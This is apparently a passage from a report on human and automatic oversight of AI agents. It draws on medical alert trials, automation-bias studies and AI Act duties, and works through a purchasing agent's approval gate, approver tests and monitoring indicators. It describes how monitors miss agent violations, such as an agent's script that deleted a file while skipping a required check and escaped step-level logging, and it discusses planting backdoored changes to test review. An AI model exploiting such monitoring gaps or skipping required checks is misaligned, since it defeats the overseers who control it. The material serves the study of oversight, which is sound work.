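Medical trials can show what happens when a prompt changes people's decisions. Warfarin, a blood thinner, is much more likely to cause bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned clinicians who had ordered both drugs. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial, published in 2010, that compared these calls with a nearly hard stop among 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals.

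In the alert group, the clinician saw a warning that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic, and the system did not process the order. The clinician could override the alert by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. Responses were desirable after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 cases in the other group that would have triggered an alert. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

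The hospital's ethics board at first questioned whether withholding the alert from half the clinicians was ethical. After six months, the board stopped the trial because of the alert's effects on four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. Penn Medicine states that the delays harmed none of them. But the alerts concerned only 52 patients, so about one in 13 missed a drug they needed.

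Strom and Schinnar do not conclude that the alert did more harm than good, because nobody had established how much bleeding it prevented. The trial's measure of success could not have shown the alert's net effect, because a clinician who found a safer drug and one whose patient went without treatment would both count as successes. A company makes the same mistake if it judges its approval requests by how many actions they stop.

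### Does it help to demand a reason?

The same team tested a milder prompt in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010). The trial randomised 1,963 clinicians who might prescribe warfarin together with anti-inflammatory painkillers. One group saw an ordinary passive alert. The other had to respond to the alert, which meant giving a reason for overriding it, according to the trial's registry entry published by Veeva. Clinicians gave up the order after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of the passive ones. This difference could be due to chance, so there was no sign that requiring a response helped.

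The two trials used different drugs and control groups, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Together, the trials suggest that blocking an order changes what clinicians do, while asking them for an explanation may not.

The explanations may not be reliable either. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) cites a study of prescribers who overrode an alert and said they would monitor the patient. The researchers found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of these cases. If an employee enters "urgent repair" to release an order, the company has a record of a justification, but someone still needs to check whether anything was broken.

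### What reviews of medical alerts found

The wider evidence on alerts is more favourable. In a review by Bell and colleagues, 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing. These included 8 of the 13 randomised trials and 50 of the 56 studies with weaker designs, which is a reason to discount the overall figure somewhat. Most of the studies failed the review's quality criteria, and most did not report whether patients were better off. Researchers may also have left disappointing results unpublished.

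Success varied with the subject of the alert. Where Bell and colleagues could isolate the effect, allergy alerts improved prescribing in all four studies and dose-range checks did so in six of seven. Drug-interaction alerts, the kind used in both warfarin trials, helped in only five of ten. One possible reason is that doctors often combine interacting drugs deliberately but rarely have a good reason to prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to.

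Hussain and colleagues reviewed 39 articles on the design of alerts that prescribers could override. They found that prescribers were least likely to follow the most common type, a window that interrupts their work. Marking alerts by severity, offering a button for the usual correction and requiring a reason did not clearly help. Only sending some alerts to pharmacists, who then advised the prescriber, appeared to help.

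Their review also shows that counting clicks can understate how often prescribers accept alerts. Three studies measured acceptance both by the button the prescriber pressed and by whether the prescription changed afterwards. The second method gave rates about twice as high. In one study, prescribers accepted 18% of alerts by clicking but changed 47% of the prescriptions. Some evidently closed the window and then dealt with the problem in their own way.

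### Making a prompt worth reading

People are more likely to take a prompt seriously if they rarely see one. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, each additional alert made an override more likely, and clinicians accepted alerts more often after a long gap between prescriptions. Some overrides were probably sensible, since a patient who has tolerated a drug before may well tolerate it again. The study suggests suppressing repeat alerts for a period such as a year. TechTarget describes a review of hard stops, including a study in which clinicians accepted them well, probably because they appeared so rarely.

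Too many false alarms can also lead people to switch off the whole safeguard. Hussain and colleagues mention that before a 1997 plane crash, air traffic controllers had disabled a low-altitude warning because it so often sounded for no reason. According to Anthropic, the company Gusto said it adopted auto mode because frequent approval requests were driving its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely.

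A company might reduce the number of approval requests under a spending limit without giving up the control. Suppose the agent reorders printer paper for EUR 5,200 every month. The head of purchasing could approve the supplier, the quantity and a maximum price for six months, and a gate could release orders that meet those terms. An "always allow" button would be a worse solution because it has no end date and may cover other goods.

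The remaining requests should go to someone who can judge them, just as the alerts went to pharmacists. For a consultancy contract, this is probably the manager who needs the work and someone who does not benefit from it. The request should show the competing quotes, recent orders from the same supplier and whether the company can cancel. As with a gate, these facts should come from the company's records, not the agent's own account.

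A person who doubts an action also needs an alternative to approving it. If refusal means the office has no chairs on Monday, most managers will approve the order. They might refuse more often if they could change the quantity, ask for another quote or send the requester a question. The agent framework LangChain already lets people edit an action before they approve it. There is little evidence that such options work, since correction buttons did not clearly help in the studies that Hussain and colleagues reviewed. The warfarin trial more strongly supports giving people a quick way to override a mistaken block, and checking every few weeks whether they use it.

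A company may prefer not to offer an approve button for some actions. In auto mode, the classifier should refuse "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside address, even if the user asks. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. Its own experiment gives little reason to expect this review to help much unless the reviewer knows the system and has not already answered dozens of requests that day.

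## Training and competence requirements for operators

In Anthropic's experiment, professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A company that still wants people to approve its agents' riskier actions has to decide who is qualified to do so. Official texts often address this only with a phrase such as "competent human oversight", which the European Commission uses in its summary of Article 26 of the AI Act. The company still has to specify what a competent person must be able to do and how to check that someone can do it.

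### What the AI Act requires

Article 4 already applies to every company that provides or deploys AI, including one whose only AI system is a purchasing agent. Under the wording that the European Union adopted in July 2026, these companies must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. The measures must suit what these people already know and the setting in which they use the system. The European Parliament and Council explain that the stricter earlier duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened small ones in particular. Since no individual now has to reach a specific level of literacy, a company could arguably comply by offering a course without a test.

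Article 14 covers only high-risk systems and is more demanding. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret its output correctly
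- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely

The provider has to make oversight possible, but the deployer chooses the people who carry it out. Article 26(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers asymmetric.

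The 2026 amendments postponed Article 14 and Article 26(2) but did not change their wording. The amended Act also calls for Commission guidelines on both articles. For now, no article sets a syllabus, a pass mark or a renewal date.

### Checklists and empirical tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether a company meets Article 14. The first is a checklist. An auditor might confirm that there is a stop button, that the overseer has received adequate training, and that the overseer has been "made aware of their tendency to overtrust outputs of AI-based systems". This is cheap and shows that the training took place, but a company could satisfy the last item with a single email. A longer list does not solve the problem, because someone could always add another skill or working condition.

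The second way is an empirical test. Overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers notice faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right decisions. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes such a test, in which clinicians in a simulated intensive care unit received advice from an AI tool. Some of the advice was unsafe, such as a recommendation to greatly increase a drug that raises blood pressure when the patient's blood pressure was already high. The researchers measured whether the clinicians rejected the unsafe advice or asked a senior colleague for help.

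A test like this measures what Article 14 is meant to achieve, but it needs people who know how to run experiments. Its results may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear how often a company should repeat it. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by adding a test when the checklist is inconclusive. That order seems wrong for error-catching, because a checklist can clearly establish attendance without showing whether the overseer catches errors. A company could use the checklist for facts such as whether there is a stop button and test people directly on the rest.

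Langer and colleagues offer arguments but no experiments of their own. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the company justifies it only after an audit begins. Writing the criteria down beforehand at least prevents this late justification.

### Criteria for a purchase approver

Article 26 does not bind the company with the purchasing agent, because the agent is not a high-risk system, but the article's wording is a good starting point. The company could turn the duty into these criteria for anyone who approves orders above EUR 5,000. The numbers are illustrative.

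| Article 26(2) | Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | in a test with 20 order requests, stops at least 7 of the 8 faulty ones and approves at least 10 of the 12 sound ones | answers and score |
| Training | half-day course with practice on faulty orders; new test every 12 months and after a major change to the agent | dates; version of the agent |
| Authority | may refuse any order and suspend the agent; only the finance director may overturn a refusal, in writing | signed delegation; list of overturned refusals |
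| Support | at most 20 requests a day; access to all quotes; a trained deputy | gate's log |

To pass, an approver must know the purchasing policy well enough to recognise a split order. They must also know which statements in a request come from the company's records, which come only from the agent, and what mistakes the agent tends to make.

The test needs two types of fault. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them. An order tests for errors of commission if the agent wrongly describes it as the cheapest and a lower quote is attached. An order tests for errors of omission if it looks fine until the approver checks what the same supplier received that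 morning.

The sound orders are there to catch approvers who refuse too much.

A pass mark is less precise than it looks. If an approver catches each faulty order with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least 7 of 8 is p⁸ + 8p⁷(1 − p):

| Share of faulty orders the approver catches | Chance of reaching 7 of 8 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 70% | 26% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 81% |
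| 95% | 94% |

The test therefore screens out people who approve almost anything, but a fairly good approver will sometimes fail and a mediocre one will sometimes pass. Someone who catches only 70% of faulty orders would have a 59% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The company should limit retakes and use new cases for each. Including more faulty orders would make the result more reliable but lengthen the test. People are also likely to be more careful in an exam than on a busy afternoon, so planting a few faulty orders in everyday work is a useful later check.

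### A gate that checks certificates

Once the company records test results in a register, a gate can use them. The approval rule for the purchasing agent then looks like this:

```
release the order if total <= 5000
or if there is an approval where
    the approved order is identical to this one
    the approver is not the requester
    the approver's certificate was valid at the time of approval
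    the certificate covers orders of this size
    the approver had answered fewer than 20 requests that day
otherwise hold the order and notify a deputy
```

The gate takes the approver's identity from the company login and the certificate from the register, never from the agent. Suppose a manager's certificate expired on 30 November and she approves an order for EUR 6,200 on 3 December. The gate holds the order and displays the reason. If she passes the test the next day, she has to approve the order again because she had no valid certificate when she first approved it.

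This arrangement can stop all purchasing. If every approver took the course in the same week, all their certificates will expire a year later, so the company should stagger renewals and send reminders a month ahead. A new version of the agent could also stop purchasing overnight, so the company should test approvers on it before switching. Since anyone who can edit the register can create an approver, the purchasing department should not maintain it.

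The AI Act contains one rule of a similar form. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, for instance by their faces. It bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses where the law treats it as disproportionate. Software can count the confirmations and check both certificates. It can also help keep the confirmations separate by hiding the first person's answer from the second, although it cannot stop the two from discussing the match.

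### Does training help people catch errors?

Automation bias can be very strong, even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped a great deal, which is a reason to choose approvers who know the subject, such as purchase approvers who know what office chairs cost. But even the very experienced readers rated most of the mammograms with wrong suggestions incorrectly.

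The radiologists had years of practice with mammograms. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of doctors with specific training in AI, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

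| | Correct recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The scores average all six cases, so they understate the loss on the three with faulty recommendations. If the errors did not affect performance on the other three, an overall loss of 14 points means an average loss of about 28 points on the faulty cases.

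The trial shows that a certificate for a 20-hour course does not guarantee that its holder will catch errors. It does not show that the training failed, because everyone in the trial was trained, and untrained physicians might have done much worse with the same errors.

To measure the effect of training, researchers have to withhold it from some participants. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 36 Estonian high school students. One group read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it, while the other read only a general introduction. The students then worked on eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong for four of the puzzles.

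| | General introduction | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected correct advice | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Right decision about the advice, all puzzles | 62.5% | 57.2% |

The first difference could be due to chance, while the second was statistically significant. The last row follows from the other two because half the advice was wrong. The students seem to have become more suspicious of advice in general without getting better at telling good advice from bad. The study had so few students, and a text that took only about four minutes to read, that it cannot rule out a moderate benefit. Certifying an approver would also require more training than the students received.

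Experiments in Germany support the same conclusion. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* reports on two image-classification tasks in which the AI's advice got worse over time. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to reduce it. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), an AI literacy lesson had no significant effect on how accurately people ranked items in survival scenarios with an assistant's help. The assistant's advice was worse when it repeated more of the user's mistakes. An approver should therefore look at the quotes before discussing the order with the agent, and keep their first opinion to themselves.

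Other studies did find benefits. Puppart and Aru cite two experiments. In Chiang and Yin's, a short text warning that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. In Morrill and Noetel's, a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. The first text told people where to expect errors, which may be more useful than a general warning. But both experiments predate most people's experience with chatbots, whose fluent text may be harder to doubt. More recently, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a two-hour workshop improved how middle-school students used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term.

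*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial of help given at the moment of decision. It involved 72 physicians with AI training and again used six cases, three with faulty recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best result among the trials with professionals, but it measures only what the signals added to training, and the training may have contributed nothing. A company could show its approvers a similar light, provided it also tests what they do when the light is wrongly green.

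Many evaluations of training don't measure whether people catch errors. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people who had played the part of a language model in training rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in a control group of 133. Self-ratings like these are a poor substitute for a test. In a study described in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than others did.

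For the purchasing company, this evidence supports spending less training time on how language models work and more on faulty orders. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians form their own view first and practise in simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. This recommendation is sensible but still needs a trial with an untrained comparison group. Until then, the company should trust an approver's test results more than the training course.

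### Training without time or power

Certification can also be unfair to the people who hold the certificates. Suppose a manager receives 60 approval requests a day, has two minutes for each, and earns a bonus that depends on how quickly orders go out. If she approves a fraudulent order, the company can produce her test score and blame her, although it set the time limit and gave her a reason to hurry. She can no longer argue that nobody taught her what to look for, so the training has done more to protect the company from blame than from fraud.

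The criteria should include working conditions. Article 26(2) supports this, since it mentions authority and support alongside competence. Langer and colleagues suggest a maximum duration for oversight tasks as one possible requirement, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls the design of the overseer's job a critical and neglected part of oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says overseers should be able to override a system without harming their careers, even where the employer measures how many cases they complete. For the manager, this means removing order speed from her bonus, or at least not counting the orders she stops.

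If a proper review takes ten minutes, 60 requests take ten hours, which is more than one person's working day. To stay within a workload limit, the company can train more approvers, raise the EUR 5,000 limit, or approve routine purchases in advance. Each option costs money or increases risk, and the company's management should choose between them rather than the manager who reviews the requests.

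This reply works only if the company keeps to its own criteria. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their resources, and Article 4 does not require a limit on workload. Authority is especially hard to verify, because a signed delegation does not show what happens to people who use that authority. The list of overturned refusals helps a little, and so would asking former approvers why they left the role. Workload is easier to verify, because the gate already counts requests. If someone raises the daily maximum from 20 to 60 in a busy month, the gate's log should record who did it, so that an investigation into a bad order can begin with that decision.

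## Indicators for monitoring compliance

The gate's log in the purchasing company already counts how many requests each approver answers in a day. Such counts also help with requirements that nobody can decide case by case. An auditor can't tell from a single supplier ranking whether it is fair, but can rerun 200 rankings with the suppliers' names swapped and express the result as a number. That number can show that the company has a problem and whether the problem is growing, though it can't settle whether a particular supplier has a valid complaint.

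### Building an indicator

A monitoring indicator needs a quantity, a data source, a threshold, an owner, a review interval and a response. A dashboard that shows only the quantity leaves open when the number is bad and who has to do something about it. The purchasing company could define these two indicators, with illustrative figures:

| Part | Fair supplier ranking | Approval above EUR 5,000 |
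|---|---|---|
| Quantity | share of rankings whose first place changes when the auditor swaps the suppliers' names, minus the share that changes in an identical rerun | number of orders above the limit without a valid earlier approval |
| Data source | 200 randomly chosen rankings | suppliers' invoices, matched with the approval log |
| Threshold | more than 5 percentage points | one order |
| Owner | head of internal audit | finance director |
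| Review interval | monthly | weekly |
| Response | staff rank suppliers by hand until the auditor finds the cause | suspend the agent's ordering, contact the supplier, find the gap |

The ranking indicator requires an identical rerun because the agent may rank the same quotes differently on two runs. Suppose first place changes in 10 of the 200 identical reruns (5%) and in 24 of the 200 reruns with swapped names (12%). The difference of 7 percentage points exceeds the 5-point threshold, so the head of internal audit has to act. If names had no effect, chance would push the difference above the threshold in about 1% of months. But a real effect of 5 points would cross it in only about half of months, so a company that wants to detect small effects reliably needs a larger sample.

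The indicator also measures only the effect of names. A ranking that awards points for past orders could pass every month and still shut out new suppliers. The company could track how often suppliers in their first year rank first, but that share may fall for legitimate reasons, such as their high prices. A fall below the threshold for that share should therefore lead to a review rather than a suspension.

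A gate applies the approval rule to each order, and the indicator measures whether the gate is working. A count of unapproved orders in the gate's own log would probably always be zero, because the gate blocks every such order it receives, and orders that reach the supplier by another route don't appear in the log. Starting from the invoices reveals those orders, and adding up each supplier's invoices over a week also reveals split orders.

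*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends deciding in advance how many false positives and false negatives a monitor may produce, and recalibrating thresholds regularly and after major system changes. If a new model ranks suppliers less consistently, for example, the 5% change rate in identical reruns would no longer be the right baseline.

### The monitoring section of a Policy Card

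Mavračić makes monitoring a compulsory section of every Policy Card. It lists the events and data fields that the system must log and how long the company keeps them. It also defines detectors, which compare a logged value with a threshold, and names the owner, interval and method of a regular review. A separate section sets targets for performance over many cases and lists critical failures. These are the main entries in two of the examples:

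| | Payment agent | Medical triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Some logged fields | rule applied, amount, identity-check status | rule applied, confidence score, model version |
| Some detectors | risk score of 0.7 or more; more than 3 payments within an hour | confidence below 0.8; intake longer than 300 seconds |
| Log retention | 90 days | 365 days |
| Review | every 14 days | every 14 days |
| Targets over 30 days | policy violations in 1% of payment attempts; 95% of escalations handled on time | median of 15 minutes until a clinician has reviewed the case; clinicians consider 90% of escalations warranted |
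| Automatic failures | transfer without an identity check; transfer to a sanctioned party; override without two approvals | diagnosis or prescription without a clinician; triage without vital signs |

The 1% target resembles the risk budget of Kaptein and colleagues, except that it counts violations that have already happened. A bank with 200,000 payment attempts a month could break its policy 2,000 times and still meet the target. That may be tolerable for missing fee notices but not for payments to sanctioned parties, so the card also lists events that count as failures the first time they occur and trigger an immediate review under the card's plan for withdrawing a faulty version.

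The format's validator rejects a card that specifies no automatic failures or that keeps logs for less time than the interval between reviews. It also checks that the log includes the evidence that the rules and obligations refer to. But the checks Mavračić lists do not compare log retention with the period over which targets are measured. A card with 14 days of logs and a review every 14 days would pass, although nobody could recompute a 30-day violation rate from those logs.

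### Post-market monitoring under the AI Act

The AI Act requires monitoring of this kind for high-risk systems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, a provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements for such systems. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation.

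Deployers must supply much of the data. Article 26, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires them to monitor the system according to its instructions and inform the provider where relevant. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and notify the provider or distributor and the authorities. Deployers must also keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The payment card's 90-day retention period would therefore normally be too short for a high-risk system, although financial institutions keep their logs under financial services law.

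According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the postponement of the high-risk duties does not cover Article 72, which is in a different chapter of the Act. The article has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, but providers have little to monitor under it until the first high-risk duties begin in December 2027. The European Commission must publish guidance with a template for the plan by 2 September 2027.

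Article 72 prescribes no quantity or threshold. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into questions for providers of hiring software, such as how the monitoring plan detects declining performance and what ensures that monitoring results trigger corrective action. An indicator with an owner and a required response would answer the second question. Mavračić links the review field of a Policy Card to Article 72. This link helps an auditor find the relevant entry but does not show that the monitoring is adequate.

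### Measuring the system and its supervisors

The indicators for the system are missed violations, false blocks and escalations. A log shows how many actions were blocked or escalated, but someone has to review a sample of blocked actions to see how many were harmless, and a sample of allowed actions to find violations. The indicators for the people who supervise the system are approval rates, decision times and overrides.

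The two groups are hard to interpret separately. If approvals fall, the approvers may have become stricter or the agent may have become worse. If many approvers override the same rule, the rule is probably at fault. If one approver overrides far more often than colleagues, that person may need training or may know something the others don't. In its hospital example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) assigns this work to senior clinicians and safety teams. They review alert rates, clusters of overrides and near misses every week or month, and again after incidents or software updates. They have to distinguish random variation from systematic drift.

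An approval rate, such as the 97% among Claude Code users, says little without a matching indicator of the system. Consider three companies whose approvers each receive 1,000 requests and approve 970:

| | Harmful requests | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 29 |
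| Overwhelmed review | 200 | 30 | 170 | 0 |

The approval rate is 97% in every row, but the approvers stop 100% of harmful requests in the first row, about 3% in the second and 15% in the third. To tell the companies apart, someone has to establish independently which requests were harmful.

Decision time is similarly hard to interpret, because an approver who now takes one minute instead of three may have a better interface or may be paying less attention. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for checking an agent's work. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Extremely short times are more informative, because an approver cannot compare three quotes in four seconds.

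### Seeded tests

A seeded test inserts known violations into ordinary work and counts how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was a test of this kind. The purchasing company could place 50 faulty orders in its approvers' queue over three months. If they stop 7, the estimated catch rate p is 7/50, or 14%. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval for n seeded orders, with z = 1.96:

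(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.14 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 7% to 26%. That is narrow enough to reject a claim that the approvers catch half of all faulty orders, but too wide to detect a small improvement by the next quarter. With 500 seeded orders and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 11% to 17%, but reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 83 hours that the approvers could have spent on real orders.

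The company has to make sure a seeded order never reaches a supplier, even if an approver accepts it, and must exclude these orders from its other indicators. It should also tell approvers that such tests take place, though not when. If seeded orders are much more common than real faults, approvers may become more careful than usual, and the test will overstate how well they normally catch faults.

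The result also depends on which faults the company plants. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the planted ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They often recognised that the AI's rating was wrong but rarely revised their own. A company should therefore count the orders that approvers stop, not those they express doubts about.

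In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with a coding agent whose output contained hidden defects. One program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's example or asking the agent to check its own code might not have exposed this error. Participants resolved 27.8% of such defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. A seeded test for purchase approvers would not reveal a similar difficulty in catching hidden problems if it contained only absurd prices and no split orders.

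Testing only the approvers would also miss any activity that never reaches them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. It proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all agent activity and measuring the share that gets past every layer of monitoring and review. For the purchasing agent, this means planting some split orders below EUR 5,000, which no approver would normally receive.

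### Where indicators mislead

An indicator cannot include violations that leave no trace in its data. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that checks agents' recorded steps against rules, detected 69 of 72 violating runs and wrongly flagged 8 of 80 harmless ones. One of its errors involved an agent that ran a script to archive a file. The policy required an integrity check before the original was deleted, but the script created an unencrypted archive and deleted the file immediately. Both actions happened inside the script, so neither appeared as a separate step in the record. A company can find more of these violations by comparing the agent's record with an independent one, such as file-system logs or invoices.

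Sometimes the outcome itself is missing. If an approver refuses an order as probably fraudulent, the company may never learn whether it was. The problem is worse in medicine, where a correct warning can prevent the illness it predicted and so look like a false alarm in the data.

Samples easily miss rare violations. If one order in 10,000 goes to a sanctioned supplier, a monthly sample of 200 orders has about a 2% chance of including such an order, so a month without a recorded violation is weak evidence that the rate is low. Software should check every order for violations this serious, and reviewers should use samples for problems common enough to appear in them.

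Targets can also change behaviour for the worse. The triage card's target is for clinicians to judge 90% of escalations warranted. The easiest way to meet it is to escalate only obvious emergencies, which leaves doubtful cases without a clinician. The card would need a second indicator for patients whom the assistant should have escalated but did not. Staff can also meet the bank's target for timely escalations by approving everything quickly. A median handover time of 15 minutes can still leave some patients waiting for hours.

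Even an accurate indicator may arrive too late. An agent that places 100 orders a day can place 700 between weekly reviews. A detector that pauses the agent shortens this delay, but the company also needs a gate for irreversible payments. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* points out that a surge of alerts also lengthens the time until someone reviews and corrects each problem. Robodebt showed that even a clear and timely figure may not lead to any change.

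### What organisations have implemented and tested

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations put principles such as fairness and accountability into practice in working AI systems. Many of the studies propose an architecture or prototype, but fewer test one in realistic production or over a long period. The two people who screened the full papers had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.28 before they discussed their differences, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set of studies. The shortage of long-term tests is still plausible, because such tests are expensive and companies have little reason to publish failures.

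Detecting a change in the data seems to be the easier part. One phishing detector in the review detected changes in its incoming data within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests per second. Everyday practice is much less advanced. A study of 85 open-source projects that use software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation found that developers mostly logged technical data such as training metrics and rarely recorded fairness measures or results for subgroups. Another study, of 53,925 open-source repositories, found that experiment-tracking tools were far more common than tools for detecting changes after release. Companies' private systems may be better, but a company that does not log which suppliers it ranked first cannot calculate the fairness indicator later.

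The review also found alert fatigue among teams that run monitors, especially when alerts come with little guidance on what to do. Nirujan and colleagues add that a monitor based on a language model needs monitoring too, because its judgments can change when the provider updates the model. An apparent rise in violations may then come from a change in the monitor rather than in the agent.

Large software companies now sell reporting of this kind. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, from November 2026, announces a compliance dashboard for companies with hundreds or thousands of agents. Administrators can see which agents violate a given policy, and developers can see which policy a given agent failed. Two other views show security recommendations and data protection findings. The policies can restrict which models, tools and outside network addresses agents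 use, and can require safety filters.

These policies mainly concern how an agent is set up, so every agent can be checked instead of a sample. Such checks would quickly reveal a purchasing agent with access to the payroll system. But an agent can have every required filter and still rank suppliers unfairly. Microsoft offers separate evaluations and simulated attacks to test whether controls work. Its announcement does not report how many violations customers have found or corrected with the dashboard.

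Little field evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that an indicator led to a correction. The closest example in the review is Assess-AI, an American College of Radiology registry that monitors medical imaging AI tools across multiple healthcare facilities. A language model extracts a diagnosis from each radiologist's report, and software compares it with the AI tool's result. When the two disagree, hospital staff can examine the case and feed their conclusion back into the monitoring. This human check matters because the extracted diagnosis can itself be wrong. Nirujan and colleagues describe this process but do not report how many tools a hospital repaired, reconfigured or withdrew because of it.

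Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default is a clearer case of measurements changing a control, because the company justified it with approval rates and a seeded test. The effect on real harm is still uncertain.

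## Combining automatic and human controls

Even auto mode returns some decisions to the user, and the purchasing gate sends large orders to a manager. Most companies will use both software and people, so they have to decide which checks an action first and which can overrule the other.

### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the agent needs a person's approval for every action. Nobody has to write any rules, but the agent can work only as fast as the person answers.

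A second arrangement settles the clear cases with fixed rules. Huang and Zhou (2026) call it an approval gate in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*. Deny rules first block dangerous actions unconditionally, then allow rules let low-risk actions through, and a person decides the rest. To write the rules, the company classifies actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. The gate stops safe actions if the classification is too coarse, but a classification that is too fine is hard to maintain.

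This arrangement saves attention only if the rules settle most cases. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested it on 113 people without a software background. They supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

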